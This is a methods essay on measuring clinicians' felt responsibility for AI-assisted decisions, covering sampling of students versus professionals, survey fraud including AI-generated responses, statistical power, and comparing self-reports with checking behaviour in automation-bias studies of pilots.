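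Social pressure can push an answer up or down, depending on who will hear it. Zaal and colleagues give the example of students, who may exaggerate their drinking to fellow students and play it down to their parents. A physician might likewise claim responsibility for a decision in front of her trainees and deny it in front of the hospital's insurer. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the lower rating of responsibility is the more honest one.

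Vignettes remove most of the legal risk because the patients are invented, but for the same reason they can't show how physicians answer when the risk is real. In studies of real cases, researchers can collect ratings right after the decision, before anyone knows whether the patient will recover. They should also find out whether a court could demand the answers before promising to keep them confidential.

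An early rating also helps researchers interpret a later one. Dr. Brandt, who gave fluids under a hospital rule, rated her felt responsibility at 2 while she was expecting a lawsuit, which looks like self-protection. If she had also answered 2 on the night she gave the fluids, before the patient's lungs filled with fluid, her later rating would be much easier to believe.

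## Choosing and recruiting participants

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than physicians. They also have less reason to distort their answers about responsibility, because they don't have a licence to lose or a lawsuit to fear. But some of the pressures that distort physicians' answers also help make physicians feel responsible, and a study of students leaves out those pressures.

### What professionals bring

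An emergency physician knows enough medicine to challenge a sepsis alert. A student who cannot tell a good alert from a bad one has little choice but to accept it, and so may feel little responsibility for the decision. The physician could lose her licence over a bad decision, and her training has taught her that she is responsible for her patients, whatever the software recommends. She has probably also seen a patient die after a decision she made, which a student reading a vignette can only imagine.

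Experience does not always increase felt responsibility. A physician who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may think less about the next one than a student would about his first. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference in experience between students and physicians by adding a point to every student's rating.

### When students are enough

Students suffice for testing a general mechanism. Undergraduates were enough for Skitka's test of whether an automated aid makes people miss events, because random assignment made the groups with and without the aid comparable. But the size of the effect in students may differ from its size in professionals. Skitka's students used the aid for a little over an hour and believed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Pilots who had flown with the same system for years would have a more settled opinion of it,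 and might check it more or less often than the students did.

Students are also useful for piloting a task. They can reveal a broken button, a confusing instruction or a set of 24 cases that takes too long. A researcher with access to only 100 physicians should not use up 30 of them to find such problems. Physicians are still needed to test whether they will give ratings clustered at the top of a scale and whether they find a case medically believable.

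Researchers need to recruit professionals when they want to measure how much responsibility professionals feel, or when the study varies something that matters mainly to professionals, such as liability.

### Students, pilots and clinicians

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested students and commercial pilots in parallel on simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both samples, participants who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports fewer errors among people who felt accountable.

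Making people accountable worked less consistently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, imposed accountability had no significant effect on pilots' performance. It did seem to help the 52 undergraduates in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but only when they weren't held accountable.

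Pilots may have already felt accountable before they were told they were, in which case the announcement would have had little effect. But the study of pilots may also have been too small to detect an effect, and the undergraduates had a different task. Only an experiment that gave both groups the same task and the same announcement could distinguish between these explanations.

The survey phase of the study by Moldt and colleagues compared 93 medical students with 65 clinicians in Germany. Students saw AI as a greater threat to their professional identity than clinicians did (d = 0.69, although the reported t statistic implies 0.65). The groups hardly differed in their expectations of AI's practical benefits, such as quicker diagnosis (d = −0.02), or its social ones, such as better communication with patients (d = 0.07). Students could therefore have stood in for clinicians in a study of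 what clinicians expect of AI, but their answers would have overstated how threatened clinicians feel.

Neither result shows whether students and clinicians differ in felt responsibility. Students who feel threatened by AI might insist more on making their own decisions, or might assume that fewer decisions will be theirs. The survey also can't show that practising medicine makes AI less threatening. The clinicians were on average 12 years older than the students, and although the difference in perceived threat remained after an adjustment for age, the participants were self-selected. Some of the clinicians were researchers, educators or administrators, who may rarely make decisions about patients.

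### Experts and cadets

Professionals can also use advice differently from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers the same four tasks: guessing a man's weight from a photograph and forecasting Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice that it was leaving the European Union. After making a first estimate, participants saw advice that supposedly came from other people or from an algorithm, and could revise their answer.

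The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals largely ignored both kinds of advice. On the three forecasts, the groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the professionals were less accurate with advice from the algorithm because they used it so little. Researchers who had tested only the online workers would have expected professionals to welcome algorithmic advice.

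The professionals may have ignored the advice out of overconfidence rather than a sense of responsibility. The groups also differed in ways other than their jobs. Only 3 of the 70 professionals were women, compared with about half of the online workers, and the professionals could win an iPad, while the online workers could win ten dollars.

A more recent comparison has a similar problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public (6.5% against 11.6%; a summary table gives 14% and 23%, a similar ratio). Cadets also paid attention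 to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help people rely on it appropriately. A simpler explanation is that much of the public was guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, with no time pressure and nothing hiding the aircraft, cadets classified 77% correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues write that they controlled statistically for individual differences, but this may not be enough if much of the public did not understand the task or was not trying. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

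### Students who play managers

Some studies mix students and professionals in one sample. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, recruited 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany, with an average age of 28. Participants imagined that they were the chief information officer of a large company and needed predictions of how well software engineers would perform, which they could make themselves or leave to an algorithm. For some participants, the predictions would decide promotions, and for others, dismissals.

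If people use algorithms to escape responsibility for unpleasant decisions, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions. Participants delegated dismissals only slightly more often (25% against 21%), and the difference could be due to chance.

We can learn little about managers from this result, because Maasland and Weißmüller report participants' age, sex, nationality and education, but not how many had ever dismissed anybody. Experienced managers could have had a strong tendency to delegate dismissals that the average doesn't show. Suppose that a quarter of the participants had dismissed somebody, and that they delegated dismissals 18 percentage points more often than promotions, while the rest treated both alike. The average difference would be 4.5 points, almost exactly the 4.4 that Maasland and Weißmüller found.

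Maasland and Weißmüller argue that their sample resembles the graduates whom German companies want for management training, which fairly describes the people the result applies to. They recommend repeating the study with managers and human resources professionals. The study's outcome measure was also the choice to delegate, so even a sample of experienced managers would not have shown how responsible they felt afterwards.

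### Reaching the right people

An employer's mailing list is often the easiest way to reach professionals, because a hospital email address is good evidence that somebody works there. But researchers may not be able to tell how many people refused. Moldt and colleagues asked hospitals and student councils to pass on their invitation, so they could count the people who started the survey but not those who ignored the invitation. Kahn and colleagues knew that the course director had emailed 529 cadets, of whom 44.6% finished the survey in return for very few course points.

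Panel companies can supply physicians quickly, as one did for Liu and Wu. The researcher should ask how and when the company checked the physicians' licences. She should also find out how many AI surveys the physicians have already taken, since regular participants may recognise what she is testing.

A researcher can check licences herself where the register is public. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* (Ennis, Renner and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian study of general practitioners, nurses and pharmacists that compared each participant's name and postcode with the national register. A match shows that the physician exists but not that she filled in the survey, because an impostor can copy a name from a public register. Sending a personal, single-use link to the physician's work address largely solves this problem.

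Checking names makes it harder to promise anonymity. Ennis and colleagues had to protect the identities of the Canadian abortion providers they surveyed, so they could only look for suspicious patterns, such as combinations of answers that were medically or legally impossible. In a study of felt responsibility, one person could check the register and send out the links, while the survey recorded only that each link was valid, so that nobody could connect an answer to a name.

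Payment attracts impostors as well as busy physicians. The Australian study advertised a 40-dollar gift card and soon received many responses with names that did not match the email addresses. The Canadian study did not mention payment in its invitations but still attracted fraud. Paying participants only after checking their licences is safer than relying on not mentioning payment in the invitation.

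Refusals can distort an average even if every answer is genuine. Suppose that 40% of a hospital's physicians take part and rate their felt responsibility at 6.2 on average, while the other 60% would have averaged 5.2. The true average is 5.6, but the survey average is 6.2. Researchers can still compare groups fairly in an experiment, because they assign people at random after those people agree to take part, but the result may not hold for the physicians who refused.

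Dropout after assignment is more serious because it can make the groups differ. Of the 574 people whom Maasland and Weißmüller reached, about half finished. The final sample had 158 people who went straight to the task and 130 who first did ten practice rounds with the algorithm. If the groups started equal in size, impatient people may have quit because of the practice rounds, although a gap this size could also be due to chance. Researchers should report how many people in each group started and finished.

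### Impostors and machines

In September 2025, a team at the University of Western Australia opened an online survey on podiatry, offering a 20-dollar voucher for completing three rounds. The team expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*).

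Some fake responses were easy to recognise because they arrived in runs of ten with the same formatting, took less than five minutes or used American spelling. Others came from internet addresses in Western Australia, gave correct local postcodes and contained well-written answers. Two investigators sorted the responses independently and a third settled disagreements, but Gurr and colleagues could not confirm that the classifications were correct.

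Careful reading may not be enough to detect fraudulent responses. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites a study in which people recognised AI-generated texts only about 40% of the time, and warns that advanced bots can also solve the puzzles that websites use to keep them out. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* (2026) reports that 18 of 23 health studies in a recent review had encountered fraudulent responses. Researchers who have encountered fraud are more likely to write about it, so this doesn't mean that most health surveys are affected.

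Impostors are also a problem without AI. *Flagged for Fraud* (2025) describes a survey of women with ovarian cancer that received 576 responses within seven hours of appearing on social media. Of these, 271 claimed to meet the entry criteria, and the researchers judged all of them fraudulent or suspicious. To reduce this risk, *Developing a set of key principles for care planning* (2025) describes a plan to recruit care home staff by email and ask recipients not to share the invitation on social media.

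Fake answers are especially damaging to a study of felt responsibility, because an AI model answering as a physician will probably give the professionally correct response. If real physicians average 6.0 without an alert and 5.5 with one, and a fifth of the answers in each group are fake ratings of 7, the averages rise to 6.2 and 5.8. Felt responsibility then looks higher than it is, and the measured effect of the alert shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

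### How many people

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size in 80 out of 100 repetitions. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²,

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

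| True difference (d) | Difference in points if the standard deviation is 1.2 | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 392 |

(An exact calculation adds one or two people to each group.)

Liu and Wu's experiment had 24 physicians per group. A study of that size has at least 80% power only for differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the true difference were 0.4, the study would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time. When it did, it would overstate the difference, because an observed difference must reach about 0.58 to be significant with groups this small. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample size, so detecting a difference of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 100 people per group.

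The power calculation must use the groups that the researcher will compare. For one of their other experiments, Logg and colleagues planned on 150 participants to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4. But they divided the participants into three groups, so their comparison of advice from a person and advice from an algorithm involved only about 100 people and had closer to 50% power.

When a study compares physicians with students, recruiting more students cannot make up for a shortage of physicians. The 70 professionals and 301 online workers in the forecasting study gave about as much precision as two groups of 114 people each. Even with a million online workers, the precision would only have matched that of two groups of 140.

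To test whether an alert affects physicians more than students, a researcher needs four groups: physicians and students, each with and without the alert. She needs nearly 200 people in each group, and therefore almost 400 physicians, to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the alert's effects on physicians and on students.

### More cases per person

Giving each physician several cases seems like an easy way to get more data. But two ratings from one physician tell us less than ratings from two physicians, because somebody who feels responsible for one patient will probably feel responsible for the next. If r is the correlation between ratings by the same person, then n people who each rate m cases are worth about

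n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

people who each rate one case. With 24 physicians, ten cases each and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 ratings are worth 240 / 5.5, or about 44 people. Increasing the number of cases to 100 per physician brings this only to 48.

Kahn and colleagues counted each cadet's ten tasks as separate observations, so 236 cadets produced 2,360 observations. They rightly checked whether combining each person's answers changed the results, and report that it did not.

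Repeated cases help more when every physician handles some with an alert and some without, as in the paired sepsis cases. Using several cases also shows whether a result depends on one unusual patient. But physicians may react differently to alerts, and having 24 volunteers from one hospital rate more cases does not make the sample of physicians larger or more varied.

### Whether the questions mean the same

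Ratings from the two groups are comparable only if both understand the statements in the same way. Moldt and colleagues used identity threat items that covered confidence in one's clinical skills and the trust of one's patients. Students early in their training have little of either, so they had to imagine what a clinician could judge from experience. This may explain part of the difference between the groups.

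Moldt and colleagues calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 for the six items, using students and clinicians together. Pooling groups can make unrelated items look consistent. Suppose six items are uncorrelated within each group, but students score one standard deviation higher than clinicians on all of them. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of each, the items would correlate at 0.20 and alpha would be 0.60. The groups in this survey were probably too similar for pooling to explain much of the 0.71, but a separate alpha for each group would show whether the items were consistent in both.

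A researcher who wants to compare felt responsibility in students and physicians should begin by interviewing members of both groups, because a student who reads "This decision was mine to answer for" may think of the supervisor who will question him in the morning, which is felt accountability rather than felt responsibility. Once she has enough answers, usually at least 200 from each group, she can test for measurement invariance by checking whether the same statements group together among students and physicians, and whether each statement has a similar loading in both groups.

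The researcher also has to check whether students and physicians with the same overall feeling give the same answer to each statement. Suppose a student and a physician both feel responsible at a level of 5 and answer 5 to three of the four statements. To "I felt that it was up to me to get this decision right", the student answers 5 but the physician answers 6, because she has heard the phrase since medical school. The physician's average is then 5.25 and the student's is 5.00, although they feel equally responsible. The researcher can report the comparison both with and without that statement.

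## Comparing what professionals say with what they do

Once a researcher has recruited real professionals and knows that they understand her questions, she can test whether those who say they feel responsible also act that way. She needs to measure both stated responsibility and responsible behavior in the same people. The best-known evidence comes from airline pilots in the 1990s.

### Pilots who felt accountable

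In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published a study of airline pilots who all flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots made simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave a false warning. The experimenters told one group that they would monitor how the pilots used the automation and ask them to justify their strategies in an interview. They told the other group that the computer for collecting performance data had broken down. To make this believable, they switched off the monitors at their own station and turned the video camera away.

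The announcement made no significant difference to performance. But in a questionnaire after the flights, some pilots reported feeling more accountable than others for their performance and for their use of the automation. These pilots had double-checked the automation significantly more often and had made fewer omission errors. Mosier and colleagues had already described this pattern in 1996, but probably in the same pilots, so the two reports should not count as separate findings.

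The questionnaire measured felt accountability. But if a pilot felt accountable even though she believed nobody was recording her, she was answering only to herself, which is close to felt responsibility.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, takes the result to suggest that accountability encourages pilots to analyse their instruments more carefully. But careful analysis may instead have led pilots to report feeling more accountable, because they described their feelings after the flights. A pilot who had just cross-checked every warning might conclude that she must have felt accountable, while one who had let the automation run might rate himself lower. The researchers also had not planned the comparison in advance.

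The random assignment partly tests whether felt accountability makes pilots check. If it does, an announcement that makes pilots feel more accountable should also increase checking, and this one did not. That is some evidence for the reverse reading, that checking makes pilots feel accountable, but only if the announcement changed how accountable they felt. If pilots already felt so accountable that the announcement raised the feeling by only 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of feeling raised checking by 0.5 standard deviations, the two groups would differ in checking by only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,570 pilots per group (15.7 / 0.1²). A researcher could compare the two groups' answers to the accountability questions to see whether the announcement made pilots feel more accountable.

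An experiment with students gives better evidence that accountability can lead to checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made accountable for their accuracy or overall performance were more vigilant and made fewer errors of both kinds. Since the researchers decided who was accountable, the students' checking cannot have caused their accountability. The experiment does not show that the pilots' feelings had the same effect.

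Experience could also explain the link between the pilots' felt accountability and their checking. In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. If less experienced pilots also felt more accountable, perhaps because they had more to prove, felt accountability and checking would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### A fire that only the computer reported

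One event in these simulations lets us compare the pilots' words and actions more directly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the pilots were reminded that they could check five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's message. During the flight, the computer falsely reported a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in the questionnaire, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

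Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, so those who felt most accountable must have done so too. Feeling accountable may have helped them notice events that the automation missed, but it did not stop them from acting on this false warning.

The pilots may have believed that they had followed their own rule. Mosier reports that pilots in the 1998 study, and in a 2001 study of crews, remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, although the indicators had not been present. They used these "phantom memories" to justify the shutdown.

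Her answer does not show when the mistake arose. She may have looked at the instruments during the flight and seen what she expected, or she may have filled in the missing evidence later, when explaining herself on the questionnaire. An eye tracker could at least show whether she had looked.

The accountability ratings came from the same debriefing, so false memories could have affected them too. A pilot who wrongly remembers checking will probably rate herself as accountable. If several pilots did this, some who had hardly checked would have given high ratings, making the link between feeling accountable and checking look weaker than it was. False memories are therefore unlikely to explain the link the researchers found, and accurate memories of checking are a more likely explanation.

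### Students who passed responsibility to the aid

Skitka asked students more directly about giving responsibility away. In her first flight simulation experiment, students who had used the automated monitoring aid (AMA) rated the statement "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" from 1 to 7, then the same statement about the map task. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, which for two items means a correlation of 0.92, so the students treated the statements almost as one question.

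Skitka then correlated the answers of 39 students with their errors:

| What students reported afterwards | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid let them off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid made their responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Percentage of events they thought the aid had missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Percentage of events for which they thought it had given a wrong instruction | −0.35 | −0.44 |

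Students who agreed more strongly that they could off-load responsibility made more errors. With so few students, the size of the link is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.44 to 0.81 for commission errors.

The word "allowed" is also ambiguous, because a student could agree that the aid allowed her to off-load responsibility without having done so. Judging by the correlations, students who thought the aid made them more accurate made nearly as many errors as those who thought it took over responsibility. Both answers may just reflect how much a student had relied on the aid.

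The last two rows suggest how behaviour can shape a later answer. The more often students thought the aid had failed, the fewer errors they made. (Skitka also writes that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which contradicts these correlations.) A student who noticed a gauge in the red zone while the aid was silent avoided an omission error and discovered that the aid had failed. A student who missed the gauge also missed this evidence of failure. Catching the aid's mistakes may therefore have caused the students' low opinions of it, rather than the reverse.

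Correlations like these also depend on people behaving differently from one another. The students did vary, with one making no commission errors and 23% making all six. In the fire simulation, virtually all the pilots did the same thing, so their questionnaire answers could not have predicted who would shut the engine down.

### Recent studies

Few studies measure both felt responsibility and behaviour in the same professionals, and most studies from 2025 and 2026 measure only one. Liu and Wu recorded physicians' diagnoses but not how responsible they felt. Moldt and colleagues asked clinicians to rate responsibility in written cases, where there was no checking to record. Rezaeian and colleagues timed clinicians as they read ultrasound images, but reading times do not show whether the clinicians felt the decisions were their own.

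Aschauer and colleagues came closer to this comparison. Their managers felt less responsible when they could blame the AI, but corrected its forecast just as much. However, each manager made only one forecast, and a correction does not show how much work went into it. We still know very little about whether a physician who feels responsible for a decision checks the advice more carefully.

### Random error in the ratings

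If a study finds almost no correlation between physicians' ratings of felt responsibility and the number of results they check, the researcher should ask whether her scale was good enough to detect an effect before concluding that the feeling makes no difference.

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look smaller than it is, an effect called attenuation. The formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the behaviour record).

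Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.35, the alpha that Moldt and colleagues reported for their responsibility items, and the record of checks has 0.70, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as

0.50 × √(0.35 × 0.70) = 0.50 × 0.495, or about 0.25.

To detect a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power, the researcher needs about 29 physicians. For 0.25 she needs about 125.

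She can estimate the reliability of the checks by counting them separately in odd-numbered and even-numbered cases. If the two counts correlate at 0.54, the reliability of the full count is about 0.70 (2 × 0.54 / 1.54). Doubling the number of cases would raise it to 0.82, but the expected correlation with the ratings would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27. Replacing the rating scale with one that has a reliability of 0.80 would help more, raising the expected correlation to 0.37 with the original number of cases.

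Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This also widens the confidence interval. With 60 physicians, an observed correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.47. Dividing both ends by 0.495 gives a range from 0 to about 0.95. The formula corrects only for random errors, so it cannot correct for physicians who all choose 7 because they know it is the expected answer.

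### Checks that do not reflect the feeling

The behavioural proxy may be the problem instead. A physician whose nurse always reads the blood results aloud has no need to open them, so the log will consistently show a low count for her. That count is highly reliable but is a poor measure of how responsible she feels. The attenuation formula cannot correct for this either.

The researcher can look for other behaviour that fits the ratings better. If physicians who feel more responsible don't open more results but do call colleagues more often, she has probably been recording the wrong action. If they check fewer alerts but choose the doubtful ones, the number of checks matters less than which alerts they check. But she should choose the actions before she sees the data, because if she tries twenty, one will probably correlate with the ratings by chance.

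### Ratings and behaviour from different moments

A physician may say in March that she generally feels responsible for decisions made with the sepsis software. A log may then show that she accepted every alert within seconds on one crowded night in June, but that doesn't prove her wrong about the rest of the year.

Behaviour can change a lot with the situation. In a study that Mosier describes, pilots who received conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis and double-checked more. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately. A single rating of how responsible a pilot generally feels could not predict both patterns of behaviour.

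Even when ratings and checks come from the same cases, comparing people with one another can give a different answer from comparing each person's own cases. These numbers are invented:

| Physician | Routine case: felt responsibility | Routine case: checks | Puzzling case: felt responsibility | Puzzling case: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Castellano | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Dr. Novak | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
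| Dr. Iyer | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

All three physicians check more in the case they feel more responsible for. But Dr. Castellano, who has the highest average responsibility rating, checks the least, perhaps because she has treated sepsis for twenty years and needs fewer results. A researcher who had only each physician's averages would conclude that physicians who feel more responsible check less. The pilot study and Skitka's experiment also compared different people, so they can't show whether the same person checks more when she feels more responsible.

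### Failing to act on the feeling

Sometimes the measures are sound, and a physician feels responsible and knows what she ought to check but doesn't check it. Aviation Today lists several reasons why people might follow a computer too readily. They may choose the option that takes the least effort or treat the computer as an authority, and either could happen while they still felt fully responsible. The list also includes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with a computer feel less responsible for it. This would reduce both felt responsibility and checking, so it can't explain a case in which the responsibility ratings stay high.

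Equipment can also affect how often professionals fail to check. Aviation Today cites another study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. Individual carelessness seems unlikely to explain this threefold difference.

Researchers should be slow to accept this explanation, because a poor scale, a poor proxy or badly matched cases can produce the same result. They need to rule these out when they design the study, since they can rarely do so afterwards.

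### A design that records both

The 24 paired sepsis cases, with and without an alert and with fast or slow results, are a good starting point. The researcher adds two statements about felt responsibility to each case, and each physician rates them before learning what happened to the patient.

She randomly divides 120 physicians into two groups. One group rates each case right after deciding. The other finishes all 24 cases without being told that questions about responsibility will follow, then sees a summary of each case and rates it. The questions can't influence the second group's behaviour, but its ratings depend more on memory.

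At the end, every physician says how responsible she feels for such decisions in general. She also lists what a physician should check before acting on an alert, much as the pilots said what they would need to see before shutting down an engine. The researcher can then compare each physician's behaviour with the physician's own standard and with the experts' list.

| Explanation for a weak link | Results that would support it |
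|---|---|
| Poor scale | A physician's answers to the two statements about the same case often disagree |
| Poor proxy | The ratings are consistent and unrelated to the number of checks, but they predict other actions that the researcher chose in advance |
| Different moments or cases | General ratings do not predict checking, but ratings of the same case do |
| Failure to act | Physicians give consistently high ratings even in cases where they skipped checks that they call necessary and that would have opened at once |

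More than one explanation can be true. If the scale is poor, the researcher should improve it before she interprets the other rows.

The slow-loading results also help to test whether checking affects felt responsibility. Suppose that in cases with an alert, physicians complete an average of 15 of the 18 necessary checks when results load quickly and 9 when they load slowly, and their ratings of felt responsibility fall from 6.1 to 5.6. The researcher set the loading times, so a loss of felt responsibility cannot have caused them to differ. Checking less may have made the physicians feel less responsible, as the reverse reading of the pilot study would predict. But they may also have blamed the slow computer, so she should ask them about it.

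To test whether felt responsibility affects checking, a study must randomize something different, such as whether professionals see a message about responsibility. It also needs the same manipulation check and neutral comparison message that Liu and Wu's experiment needed.

Three months later, she studies the physicians at work. With their consent, she logs what each of them opens for the next 20 real sepsis alerts. For five of these, picked at random, the physician gets a phone message requesting the same two ratings within the hour. The other 15 show how the physician behaves when nobody asks for ratings. She must also record how ill the patients were and how busy the department was, because real cases don't come in matched pairs.

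Comparing quiet and busy shifts can change the conclusion. For example, physicians might rate their responsibility at 6.1 both in the simulation and at work, but complete 80% of the necessary checks in the simulation and only 50% at work. At work, they complete 75% on quiet shifts and 35% on busy ones. These physicians act on their sense of responsibility when they have time, so a hospital would do better to hire another physician for the busy shifts than to remind everybody whose decision it is. If the rate were 50% on quiet shifts too, lack of time would be a poor explanation for the gap between the simulation and work.

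### When the measures still disagree

Researchers have good reason to give priority to behaviour. A physician who looks at the blood results helps a patient with sepsis, however the physician feels about the decision. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a rating, and it doesn't depend on memory. The pilots knew that the message was not enough, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested that they were safe from a false fire warning.

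Researchers cannot observe felt responsibility by counting clicks. A physician who checks every result may only fear a lawsuit, so calling her responsible because she checks would replace the feeling the researcher set out to measure with something easier to record. Feelings may also affect what a physician does after a decision, such as whether she thinks about a mistake and tells her colleagues about it, which a log of that decision would not capture.

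Each side is right about a different question. A hospital that wants to know whether its physicians catch the software's mistakes should go by what they do, even if they all rate their responsibility a 7. A researcher who claims that alerts make physicians feel less responsible needs the physicians' own reports, because a drop in checking can support that claim but can't establish it. Neither should average the two measures into one score, because a high rating would then hide a low number of checks.

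The less important measure can still help explain the other. An airline that knew only that its pilots had shut down a healthy engine might teach them that a fire message needs confirmation. The questionnaire showed that they already knew this, and some believed they had seen the confirmation. Practice reading the other indicators after a false warning would probably help them more than another lesson on the rule.
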